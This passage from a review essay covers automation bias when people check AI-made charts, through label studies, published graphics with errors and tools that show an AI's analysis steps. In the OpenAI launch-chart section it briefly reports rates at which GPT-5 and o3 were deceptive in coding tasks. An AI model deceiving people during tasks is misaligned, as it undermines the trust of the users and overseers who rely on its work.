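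Participants' explanations indicate that content mattered most. Of 112 usable answers, 60 mentioned the data or how useful the charts were, 22 mentioned trust in the source, and seven mentioned the charts' appearance. Participants differed in which source they trusted. One found both panels equally helpful but chose the algorithm's because people make mistakes and the "algorithmical one most probably does not", while another wanted a "human touch". About 14% of all participants followed their stated preference even though the other panel scored higher for relevance. Choices did not differ noticeably between people with more and less experience of data analysis.

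Participants chose between useful charts, none of which contained planted errors, so the experiment cannot show whether either label made people less careful about accepting a wrong chart. It also took place before ChatGPT, when chart recommendations typically came from features inside programs such as Tableau and Power BI. Many participants may have associated the word "algorithm" with reliable arithmetic, whereas chatbots have a reputation for inventing facts.

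### Newer tests of an AI label

The closest recent test of an AI label on visual material used 3D scientific images and expert participants. *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists about fifteen ways to alter an image. Participants saw short animations that switched between an original image of a teapot scene and an altered version. They rated how acceptable each change would be if a human designer had made it, then rated the same changes as if an AI had made them.

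Experts rated every kind of change as less acceptable when an AI had supposedly made it. The gap was larger for changes they readily accepted from a human, such as moving the camera or adjusting the lighting. They gave the least acceptable changes, such as altering the shape of the data, low ratings whether a human or an AI had supposedly made them. Some participants said they expected a human to understand the data and take responsibility for the result.

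The size of this penalty is uncertain because everyone rated the human version first. Seeing the same image again with an AI label probably made the purpose of the comparison obvious, and some participants may have felt they should answer differently. The scores also measure what experts consider proper, which may differ from what they do. At the end of the survey, 27 said they would use an AI tool to improve visualizations, 51 said they might, and 13 said no.

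Neither chart study combined the label with an actual error. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, did so with text. They showed 505 Americans 32 online comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw one of four labels describing who had written the comments, or no label at all. They rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for the flawed comments:

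| Label | Logic rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by an AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated sound comments similarly under every label, but they judged flawed comments far more leniently when they believed that a human had taken the lead. An AI label produced nearly the same rating as no label. Participants who saw the two human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they examined the comments less closely. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the word "AI" made people less careful. However, checking an argument for a fallacy requires only the argument, and the participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, whereas a novice with a chart has no comparable preparation.

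Other experiments with text have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults considered content less accurate when it had an AI label. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested such labels on science texts with 433 participants. According to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about their study, the label made true information seem less credible and false claims seem more credible. Nahar and colleagues found no such increase in credibility for flawed arguments, so the effect may depend on whether people are judging facts or reasoning.

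### Label, effort or appearance

An AI label is the least convincing explanation for why novices accept wrong charts. In these studies, the label sometimes lowered trust and sometimes made little difference. The main exception was for the false claims in Lin and Zhang's study. The label also cannot explain why someone accepts one ChatGPT chart and questions another, since they know both came from ChatGPT. But people's beliefs about AI could still affect how closely they look at all its charts, as the association with attitudes suggests.

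The causal evidence is strongest for effort, because Beck and colleagues assigned it at random and counted how often people accepted wrong values. Effort had a modest effect of around five percentage points in the baseline group, whereas participants' success at catching errors differed by about 50 points between a swapped digit and a broken rule. The researchers did not design the tables for a precise comparison, but a gap this large suggests that recognising an error was a bigger obstacle than having to correct it.

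Appearance may matter too, since the novices in the ChatGPT study often trusted charts because they looked clear. *Vistrust*, a 2023 experiment, found that trust in line charts fell as the charts became more complex. Complexity had little or no effect on trust in bar charts, which participants liked less to begin with. A polished look can also cause distrust. MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data* describes viewers who took some charts for advertisements because they were so neatly arranged. These studies measured trust in charts, not whether people accepted errors in AI-made ones.

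The effect of a chart's appearance is also hard to separate from the effect of the effort needed to check it. A cluttered chart looks less trustworthy and takes longer to check, so a person might reject it for either reason. Researchers could test this by putting the same wrong value in a polished chart and a plain one that are equally easy to read. If people accepted the polished chart more often, effort could not explain the difference.

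## Published graphics whose errors were missed

Participants in experiments usually judge AI output alone, with little at stake. Several people normally see a graphic before it is published and could stop it, and readers may then notice errors those people missed. A weather office, a school and an AI company have each published graphics with obvious errors. Nobody has established whether any of the makers were visualization novices, and only the company's graphics were charts in the ordinary sense.

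### Invented towns on a weather map

In January 2026, the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts further south in "Whata Bod", two towns that don't exist. *'Whata Bod'*, a Washington Post article by Mellen, reports that several other places on the map had spelling or geographical errors.

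An agency spokeswoman confirmed that a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background for the forecast, and said that this map "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". By her account, AI did not produce the forecast itself. The wind figures may have been correct, but residents who could not find their town on the map could make little use of them.

Forecasters at the office could have caught the errors by reading the town names, since they presumably know the area. John Sokich, who worked for the agency for 45 years, told Mellen that the agency rigorously tests products before they become operational and that its policy is to label experimental ones. He thought the missing label was an oversight. A label might have made readers more careful, but it would not have corrected the names.

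Mellen does not say who first noticed the error. The post came down on Monday, the same day the Washington Post asked about it. The agency called this a quick correction, but a Saturday wind forecast is of little use by Monday. The replacement also looked AI-made but had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

In an earlier case, on November 25, the agency's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a wind map with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo in the corner. The agency has not confirmed that AI made the image, although the logo is strong evidence. The errors were easy to see, but the map was still online more than five weeks later, when Gizmodo reported on the Missoula map.

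### The school agenda

In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its pupils printed agendas for the new school year. A map of the United States in the agendas labeled Kentucky "Venecky", Illinois "Vitoiis" and South Carolina "Sorth Cuanto". The agendas also had a garbled periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon.

According to WDRB's *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), a local news report, a pupil found the error on the first day of school and joked to his mother on the drive home that they lived in Venecky. She emailed the principal that day and says she never got a reply. The school acted the following Wednesday, or possibly the same day. Administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 of the booklets and told them to have pupils tear those pages out. The errors had gone unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, before the first day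 of school.

WDRB reported in a follow-up, *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, that the school had designed the agenda and the district had printed it, at a cost of more than $3,000. Staff at both could therefore have checked it. The district did not say who designed the agenda or, in its statement, whether anyone proofread it.

Checking would have required hardly any expertise, because people in Louisville know which state they live in. In the cost model, the chance of spotting the error was close to 1, and reading the pages would have taken a few minutes. If the whole $3,000 was at stake and only one booklet in a hundred had errors this serious, the check would still have been worth 0.01 × 1 × 3,000 = $30. Skipping it is therefore hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The school and the printer may each have assumed that the other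 had read the pages, but there is no evidence of this.

AI use is an inference in this case. Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026) noted that the district had not confirmed it, and the district's later statement to WDRB doesn't confirm it either. The statement says that information from "online resources, AI tools, published materials, or other sources" needs careful review, a list that covers almost any source. The main evidence is the nonsense words on the map. A person copying a map might misspell Illinois but would be unlikely to write "Vitoiis", whereas image generators often produce words like this.

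Novak (2026), in *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, tried to identify the tool by asking four chatbots for a labelled US map. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate maps, but Gemini produced gibberish, including a state called "Nontana" next to Montana. The test shows that a widely used system could still make such errors in August 2026, but not that the school used Gemini. Novak notes that the images could also have come from an older generator or specialised school software.

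Even if AI did make the pages, the mistake might not be a case of automation bias. Someone who never looked at the map did not weigh the AI's output against other evidence. They may have skipped the check because they trusted the AI, but they might equally have skipped checking a colleague's map.

### OpenAI's launch charts

OpenAI staff published charts with visible errors when they presented GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. FlowingData, a website about data visualization, pointed out that the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning and 74.9% with it. An older model, o3, scored 69.1%, so GPT-5's lead was moderate, but the bars made it look much larger.

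Another chart compared how often the models were deceptive in coding tasks. Its labels gave GPT-5 a rate of 50.0% and o3 a rate of 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. The o3 rate is about 2.9 times that figure, which matches the bar heights, so the error was in GPT-5's label.

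In the software chart, by contrast, the labels were right and the bars were wrong. Viewers could tell that each chart contained an error by comparing the marks with the labels, but they could not tell from the slide which were correct.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the errors in the GPT-5 launch charts on human error by people who "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. FlowingData notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had made the charts with ChatGPT. Altman's explanation does not rule this out, because the tired staff could have used AI. But there is no evidence that they did, only the suspicion that an AI company would use its own product.

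If Altman's account is complete, people made these charts without AI, and their colleagues missed the errors. The makers had the correct figures, plenty of expertise and a large audience that gave them reason to avoid mistakes. An obvious error in a published graphic is therefore weak evidence that AI made anyone less careful. Showing that would require comparing how often similar errors get through in graphics made with and without AI.

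Viewers noticed the problem almost at once. A post from the same day in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) mentions a correction. OpenAI fixed the charts on its website, but the launch video still contained the incorrect versions when PC Gamer wrote about it at least four days later.

### Pictures of charts and charts from code

An image-generation model can produce nonsense state names or bars that contradict their labels, because it draws both letters and bars as parts of an image. These errors are unlikely when a language model writes plotting code.

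*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-generation models on requests for 600 infographics, which combine charts with text and illustrations. Each request included the data and a description of the design. An AI judge answered yes-or-no questions about each result, such as whether all the data items were present. On samples that human experts also assessed, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with theirs.

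| Model | Title checks passed | Checks for missing data passed | Checks of size or proportion passed | Infographics with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 98% | 84% | 86% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 95% | 34% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60% | 38% | 48% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 54% | 21% | 26% | 7% |

The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of all checks but got only 49% of the infographics completely right. There were almost nine checks per infographic, so if errors were independent, about 39% of the infographics would have passed every check (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The higher actual figure suggests that errors tended to cluster in the same images.

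The table also suggests that better lettering can hide bad data. Seedream 4.5 passed 95% of the title checks but only 34% of the checks for missing data, so its infographics would often have a good heading above an incomplete chart. Readers who have learned to recognise AI images by their garbled text would find nothing suspicious in the heading. Nano Banana Pro made a subtler mistake of this kind when asked for a chart of the 15 most visited websites. It drew 16 bubbles, an error a reader would notice only by counting them.

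These models date from before January 2026, and even models with similar names differ in reliability. The plain Nano Banana model passed only 65% of the title checks, far fewer than the Pro version. Novak's Gemini map came from Nano Banana, but Novak does not say which version. A user who knows only that "Gemini" made a map may not know how reliable it is likely to be.

*PaperBanana* (2026) compared the two methods in a system that makes illustrations for scientific papers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote code for statistical plots, and Nano Banana Pro drew them as images. The images scored higher for readability and appearance but lower for faithfulness to the data. They were accurate for simple plots, but in dense ones the model invented numbers or repeated elements. Novices who judge a chart by how clear it looks, as many did in the ChatGPT study, may therefore prefer the less faithful version.

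Drawing charts with code avoids these drawing errors, but the numbers can still be wrong. In the *DEEPCHART* test by Tang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's code produced a valid image in 98% of market-report tasks, but its calculated values scored 0.45 out of 1 on the test's rough measure.

### Which errors become known

Known incidents misrepresent published errors as a whole because of a selection effect, in which some errors are much more likely than others to come to light. The weather map, the agenda and the OpenAI charts all contradicted something that a reader could see or already knew. The press also had a good reason to cover them, because funny errors such as "Whata Bod" make a better story than a wrong average.

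Hansler (2026) reports in *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* that a map of Africa the US State Department showed at an AIDS conference in July 2026 had all six labelled countries in the wrong place. The country names were real, so someone who cannot place Malawi on a map would have seen nothing odd about its label. Attendees noticed the errors and posted screenshots. A Reuters analysis in The Jerusalem Post (2026) found a watermark indicating that OpenAI's tools had made the image. The department blamed a team member who had hastily changed the slides.

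Noticing errors in numbers may require much more specific knowledge. Mat-Su Sentinel's *Mat-Su superintendent cites incorrect data in homeschool funding presentation after AI use* (2025) describes an Alaskan school superintendent who criticised the state's system for funding correspondence schools, citing what he took to be spending data from the school district in Galena, Alaska. The figures came from an AI-generated summary on a website and belonged to a district in Illinois. Officials from the Alaskan district found the mistake, but most of the audience had no reason to know what Galena spent. The error was in a presentation rather than a chart, but a bar chart of the same figures would have looked no less convincing.

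When OpenAI corrected its software chart, it added a note that it had tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, according to PC Gamer. The missing 23 could matter because GPT-5's 74.9% was only just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 others, its score on the full set would have been about 71%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. Either company's model could therefore have come out ahead. Leaving out the tasks may have been justified, but even accurately drawn bars would not have revealed the omission.

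Some invented numbers show how misleading a list of known incidents can be. Suppose organisations publish ten graphics with garbled names and fifty charts with a wrong total. If each garbled graphic has a 50% chance of public exposure, about five will become known. If each wrong total has a 1% chance, the probability that none of the fifty becomes known is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

The public record would then most likely contain several garbled graphics and no wrong totals, even though wrong totals were five times as common. The record could look the same if there were no wrong totals. Without an estimate of how likely each kind of error is to become public, readers can infer very little about the number of errors from the number of known incidents.

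A calculation error may never be recorded as an AI incident, even if someone finds it. Gibberish and watermarks suggest that AI made a graphic, but a mean calculated by ChatGPT looks the same as one calculated by a person. Incident databases that rely on news reports have the same problem, and are unlikely to include a wrong total that no journalist hears about. For example, the OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, consists largely of an AI-generated summary and a list of press articles.

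Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of published charts, recalculating their values from the source data and asking the publishers how they made each chart. The sample would have to include charts made without AI, since the OpenAI case gives no reason to assume those are correct.

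## Tools that show the steps behind a result

A wrong total can go unnoticed in a chart because the finished image doesn't show the calculation behind it. Sense-making tools are interfaces that help a user understand how a result was produced, for example by showing the steps, the intermediate data or the sources. Their designers hope to make errors easier to spot and checking less work, since a user who can see each step doesn't have to reconstruct it.

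Researchers have tested several such tools on programmers, data specialists and students with some experience of analysis, but not on visualization novices. Most tasks ended in a table or a list rather than a chart. A novice such as a café owner would probably get less out of these tools, since most require the user to know what a filter or a merge does.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. All worked at a research institute and regularly analysed data in Python. Each spent about an hour on one task, such as cleaning a dataset on food choices or finding patterns in Airbnb prices, and together they wrote 301 prompts.

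In 106 of these prompts (35%), the analysts told ChatGPT how to do the work, and in 36 of those they corrected a wrong assumption it had made. They used another 76 prompts to explore the data and 57 (19%) to help verify a result. One analyst saw that the United States was missing from a set of heat maps and asked whether it was missing from the data files too. The novices in the Davis study rarely asked such questions.

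Even the experienced analysts had trouble keeping up. ChatGPT gave them an average of 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation at a time, and a typical conversation included 20 messages from the AI. When an early assumption turned out to be wrong, they had to search that history to find it. They wished for an undo button, and some tried telling ChatGPT to ignore its earlier data cleaning and start again.

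### One request in two interfaces

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two interfaces, Phasewise and Stepwise, that list the AI's assumptions separately from the code and let the user edit them. One request in their experiment was for the ten job titles with the highest mean salary for remote work at US companies. The country codes in the data need cleaning, so a simple filter misses some US companies, and the AI overlooks the Remote Ratio column, which contains the information about remote work.

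Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases:

1. The AI lists the columns it considers relevant, with its assumptions about each. It might assume, for example, that every American company has the code "US". The user can open a summary of the values in that column, see that the codes vary and correct the assumption. The user can also add the Remote Ratio column if it is missing, and change the assumptions about what the final table should look like.
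2. From the corrected assumptions, the AI writes a plan in everyday language, such as filtering the companies, averaging the salaries for each job title and sorting the averages. The user can edit or delete steps, and tick optional ones that the AI suggests.
3. The AI turns the plan into code and runs it. The user can edit the code and open the intermediate tables.

Stepwise instead works through the request one subgoal at a time. After loading the data, it might propose keeping only American companies and state its assumptions about the country codes. Once the user approves, it writes and runs the code for only that step. The user can open the resulting table and look for missing companies before the AI starts the step on remote work. The user has less to take in at once but cannot see what the AI plans to do next.

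Both interfaces have a side panel where users can ask about a line of code, have the AI rewrite it or run a separate query on the data. For example, a user could ask for a list of all the country codes without changing the main analysis. One participant selected a line that looked for the exact code "US" and asked the AI to accept any code containing those letters. This fix is quick, but it would also match "AUS" if the column contained that code.

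### Feeling in control and finding errors

To test the interfaces, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 18 people at a large research university who were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data. Each person did two tasks with Phasewise, two with Stepwise and two with a conversational tool modelled on ChatGPT, and had 15 minutes per task. The conversational tool also listed its assumptions, but users could not edit them or the code.

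The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed at first, with two known problems in each task. Participants knew that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. Whenever they said they had finished a task, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained.

| | Conversational tool | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 36 | 36 | 36 |
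| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed after a false finish | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

Participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks, but this success rate depended heavily on the experimenter. Participants declared a task finished 31 times while the result was still wrong, and a user working alone would have kept the wrong answer. The number of these false finishes is therefore a better measure of how well people checked than the success rate.

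False finishes were least common with Stepwise, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). The experiment had 36 tasks per tool, too few to reliably detect a real drop from 13 false finishes to 8. The times did not differ significantly either, and they are only approximate because participants were thinking aloud. In the cost model's terms, neither the cost of a check nor the chance of finding an error changed measurably.

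Participants did feel more in control with both new interfaces, and found it easier to step in when the AI went wrong. They also found results easier to verify, though this difference only just reached the researchers' threshold for significance. One participant said that Stepwise's frequent stopping points helped the results "to be correct all the time". That participant was one of five who failed to complete at least one task, though the study does not report which tool they were using when they failed.

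Several features of the interfaces may explain why better control did not clearly lead to better checking. Participants still verified results largely by reading code, and one said that "you have to know how to code" to do it. The assumptions on the screen did not always match what the program did, because the code the model wrote sometimes left out a user's edit. When a user changed an early assumption, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded any later edits, so some participants avoided early corrections. The novices at Davis had a similar reason to be wary of asking ChatGPT for one small change.

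The display sometimes prompted participants to question assumptions. In a task about Korean dramas, one participant saw the genre "Unknown" in Phasewise's column summary and immediately corrected the assumption about genres. Another admitted to accepting the conversational tool's fixed assumptions without much thought, but looked more critically at the editable ones. However, the column summaries also added clutter, and participants found Phasewise significantly more overwhelming than the conversational tool.

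### Drawing the program as it runs

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built WaitGPT to make the code itself easier to follow. Seven of the eight experienced ChatGPT users they first interviewed hardly opened the code panel while ChatGPT was working. As the AI writes the code, WaitGPT turns it into a diagram. Boxes represent the tables, the results and the operations, such as a filter or a sort, and lines connect them in order. A small grid representing the data moves along the lines and gets shorter when the table loses rows.

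In the researchers' example, a college lecturer uploads one spreadsheet of student profiles and another of assignment scores. When the AI merges them, the grid shrinks, so the lecturer can see that some rows have disappeared. The lecturer clicks on the merge, changes it to match students by ID number and reruns the program without writing a new prompt. For the café's missing cake sales, the display would help only if the program deleted the rows with unreadable prices. If it kept the rows and blanked the prices, the grid would stay the same size.

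WaitGPT builds its diagram from the code and from running it, whereas the assumptions in Phasewise and Stepwise are the language model's own account of its work. The diagram therefore cannot show a step that the program never carried out. But it can leave out details. If the AI writes a custom function, the diagram labels it as one without showing what the function does.

Xie and colleagues tested the tool with 12 postgraduates, who rated their skill in data analysis at 3.67 out of 5 on average. Each judged whether the AI's code was correct in ten tasks, half with the diagram and half with only the commented code. Six of the ten programs contained an error, and the table shows how often participants judged these six correctly.

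| Error in the program | With diagram | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values stored as text, which can put 9 above 10 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Aggregated the data in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Failed to remove duplicates (two tasks) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Total | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The sorting task accounts for the whole difference. On the other five tasks, each group made 19 correct judgments out of 30. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily participants could go from the diagram to the data table, where they could presumably see that the order was wrong.

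Whether the diagram helps may depend on the kind of error. When the AI left out a step, participants judged 14 of 24 cases correctly either way, with or without the diagram. This makes sense, because a diagram shows only the steps a program performs. In one of these tasks, the AI listed the ten highest-paid current employees but did not exclude those on leave. Every step in the diagram could look reasonable, so users had to think of the missing filter themselves. With six people per cell, one different answer changes a result by 17 percentage points, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

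The diagram did not save time overall, as participants took an average of about 141 seconds with it and 136 without it across the ten tasks. In Xie and colleagues' data, participants were slower with the diagram on three of the four tasks about flight prices, although the researchers write that it was quicker for those tasks. They did not balance the groups for expertise, which could have shifted the results in either direction.

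As with Stepwise, the participants' impressions were much more favourable than their performance. They found the work far less demanding with the diagram, and 10 of the 12 said it made them more confident that the results were correct. The researchers had prompted them to look at the diagram, so people might use it less in ordinary work.

### Following an agent that works on its own

A step-by-step display becomes harder to use when the AI pursues several lines of inquiry at once. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for overseeing AI agents that plan and carry out long analyses with little human input. In AdaLens, one agent makes the plans and hands them to several others, which write code, run it and report their findings.

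The AdaLens display borrows from storyline charts, which draw each character in a story as a line and bring the lines together when characters share a scene. In AdaLens, each line is a column of data, and lines come together at pieces of analysis. Time runs from left to right. Each piece of analysis has a card that shows its status while the agent works and a summary afterward. Small symbols on the card stand for individual findings, and clicking one shows the code, plot and output behind it.

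Users can act on what they see without writing a prompt. They can tell the agent to focus on or ignore a finding or column, or to elaborate on a finding. They can also pause, change or stop any piece of analysis while the others continue. The lines offer a simple check that requires no code. If an agent reported on the café's profits and no line ran from the column of costs to that finding, the owner would have good reason to doubt it.

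Liu and colleagues watched two professional analysts use AdaLens on their own data, and both cases show how an analyst can follow a process closely without testing its conclusions. The first analyst wanted to know how a social media score called "hot_degree" related to other columns. He stopped the analysis of categories and yes-or-no variables before it produced anything so that he could focus on numbers. AdaLens then found a formula based on three numerical columns that accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score. This close fit does not show that the platform calculates the score that way, and the analyst did not learn whether the variables he had set aside also mattered.

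The second analyst explored data from a single basketball game. AdaLens reported that blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James were much more frequent in the first period than in the third. The analyst clicked "Elaborate" to find out why, and received a more detailed account. But one game includes only a few blocked shots between any two players, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The "Elaborate" command prompts the agent for the mechanism and root causes of a finding, on the assumption that there is something to explain.

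In the user study, 12 students with some experience of data analysis rated the tool's usability at 87 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, an excellent score. Nine completed the set tasks without extra guidance. When free to explore, 11 went back to earlier findings and looked at the evidence or columns behind them, so the display got people to look beyond the summary.

All 12 students in Liu and colleagues' study thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than a chat window. However, the study did not compare AdaLens with another tool, so the students were comparing it with chatbots from memory, after 15 minutes of tasks and ten of free use. Four said that seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control. Liu and colleagues did not plant errors or measure whether anyone caught one, so we cannot tell from the study whether those feelings were justified.

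### When a diagram persuades

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025), seeing how a tool reached its answers seems to have made people trust wrong ones. The researchers built LinkQ, a tool that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things such as films, actors and prizes. A language model translates the user's question into a database query. LinkQ shows a diagram of the stages and highlights the current one. It also displays the query, draws the chain of facts that the query will look up, and explains each item in it.

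The researchers observed 14 AI and data science practitioners. All had some experience with knowledge graphs and language models, and eight considered themselves experts on knowledge graphs. The researchers told them in advance that LinkQ would make mistakes, showed them an unexpected result in a demonstration and put warning icons beside text that might be wrong. They also deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

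Participants still found reasons to accept wrong answers. LinkQ gave one participant *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for best picture in 2023. This person remembered the film as old, but wondered whether the award was for the recent sequel. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security flaws for Google Chrome, another participant decided that such a well-supported program probably had none. The *Gladiator* case comes close to the strong form of automation bias, because the participant had noticed a good reason for doubt.

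Li and colleagues are most suspicious of the diagram of stages, which was the participants' favourite part of the display. People liked seeing what the AI was doing and tended to conclude that it was working properly. Experts relied more on the drawing of the query. If it matched their own idea of how to look up the answer, they generally believed the result, and one was certain that an answer would be correct even before running the query. Participants with little knowledge of these databases almost never looked at the query, because they could not tell whether it was right.

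The evidence that the diagrams caused the overtrust is only suggestive. Li and colleagues inferred the effect from what participants said and did. They did not count how many wrong answers people accepted, and nobody used a version of LinkQ without the diagrams. Many participants checked carefully. Seven followed links to the sources and five looked up related facts, while four accepted an answer without further checks. Some extra trust was also justified, because in a separate test with 120 questions, LinkQ was right 54% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of question, compared with 13% to 54% for GPT-4 alone.

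The endangered-animals experiment by Irons and colleagues did include a comparison, and its results suggest the same conclusion. But its participants saw the AI's explanation instead of the source, while LinkQ's users could consult both.

### Displays that can contradict the answer

The case against showing the AI's steps is that a sensible sequence shows only that the AI followed a procedure, yet people easily take it as a sign that the result is right. The steps also give users the AI's framing of the problem before they have formed their own. In the returned-orders task, a clear diagram of the AI adding up the units would make 5 look like a well-founded answer, although the question was about products.

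This objection applies more to some displays than to others, because a display is useful for checking to the extent that it looks different when there is an error. LinkQ's diagram goes through the same stages whether the query is right or wrong. WaitGPT's grid, however, can visibly shrink when a merge goes wrong, and in the maze experiments the highlighted path ran through a wall when the AI's suggestion was false.

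Let *p* be the chance of an error before the user looks, *d* the chance that the display reveals an error if there is one, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm about a correct result. If the user looks and sees nothing wrong, the remaining chance of an error is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 10%. If a display with *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1 shows nothing suspicious, the chance of an error falls to about 3.6%, so the user can reasonably feel more confident. For a diagram that looks the same whether or not there is an error, *d* and *f* are both 0 and the chance of an error stays at 10%, so a user who becomes more confident after watching it is showing automation bias.

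A drawing of a query might have a high *d* for a database expert but not for a novice, who would be wrong to be reassured by it. A tool designed for transparency could in this way increase automation bias among the people who understand it least, though none of the evaluations, including LinkQ's, tested that.

Li and colleagues conclude that displays should challenge users' assumptions as well as explain what the system did. They suggest marking where the AI was uncertain and showing alternative or contradictory interpretations next to the answer. One participant wanted to see which other entries named "Poseidon" the AI could have picked when asked about the film. For the returned orders, a similar display could show that the answer is 5 when counting units and 2 when counting different products. A novice would then only have to recognise which count the question asked for, without having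 to think of the alternative themselves.

Such a display would also expose the errors that WaitGPT's diagram did not, if the system could identify the missing step. If a note said that the list of highest-paid employees included people on leave, a user could decide whether that mattered. But a model that left out the filter for people on leave when writing the program may leave it out again when generating alternatives. And if every chart came with several alternatives that made no difference, users would probably learn to skip them. Li and colleagues have not yet tested a display of this kind.

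### Finding a claim in the chart

A tool could also challenge readers by requiring them to find the evidence in the chart for each sentence of the AI's commentary. Before accepting that sales fell sharply in autumn, for example, the café owner would have to click on the bars that show it.

Some of ChatGPT's commentary in the Davis study would have failed this test. Lee and colleagues describe ChatGPT drawing conclusions about film budgets from a bar chart that showed only return on investment. A user asked to point to the budgets would have found none. Another chart used the same colour for two categories, so a user looking for the data behind a claim about one of them would at least have discovered that the chart was unreadable.

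However, the test would not have prevented the participants' own false conclusions, because they had not copied these from ChatGPT's commentary. As Lee and colleagues point out, a chart made by AI is both the evidence for the AI's interpretation and another output that needs checking. If the bar for cakes is too short because sales are missing from the data, the café owner can check the claim that coffee outsold cakes against the chart, find that the bars match it, and be more convinced than before.

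Another risk is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea they see. Someone who has just read that sales fell sharply will look for a fall, and may settle for a small dip on a truncated axis. The system could reduce this risk by asking the user what happened to sales in autumn before revealing its own interpretation. Researchers have tried similar measures in other fields, requiring people to reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. Lee and colleagues caution that these methods generally assume people can form a sound judgment of their own. The CALVI results give some reason to doubt that assumption, since most people fell for misleading charts even with no AI commentary to anchor them.

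Ahn, Kim and Bach (2026) argue in *Disrupting Cognitive Passivity* that chatbots give ready answers when a learner would benefit from working through the problem. If a novice asks whether to use a pie chart or a bar chart, the chatbot may recommend a bar chart, and the novice gets a better chart without understanding why it is better. A system could first ask what the chart should help its readers compare. But this question would annoy an expert who wants quick confirmation, so Ahn and colleagues want systems to adapt to what the user needs at the time. They acknowledge that this is hard with novices, who often do not realise that they would benefit from thinking a problem through.

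The measured results so far concern learning and preferences. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in later exams without it. This suggests that ready answers can hinder learning, but it does not show that questions would help anyone find an error in a chart.

Ahn and colleagues also describe their earlier experiment with a chatbot that coached people on chart design by asking questions and prompting them to reflect. It got people to think more deliberately about their designs. Participants who were still exploring or developing a design overwhelmingly preferred it to a chatbot that gave direct feedback, but those who were already evaluating a design preferred the direct feedback. This could be a problem for a tool that uses questions to help people catch errors, because people who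 receive a finished chart are already at the evaluation stage.

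## Editing charts by direct manipulation

In a chat window, a user who spots a fault in an AI-made chart usually has to describe the correction in words. Direct manipulation is an older alternative in which the user acts on visible objects or controls and sees the effect at once. For example, the user can drag a slider to start a bar chart's axis at zero and watch the bars change.

### Control or delegation

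The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term in 1982 for a style of interface that people seemed unusually fond of, including early spreadsheets and video games. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman lists its main features:

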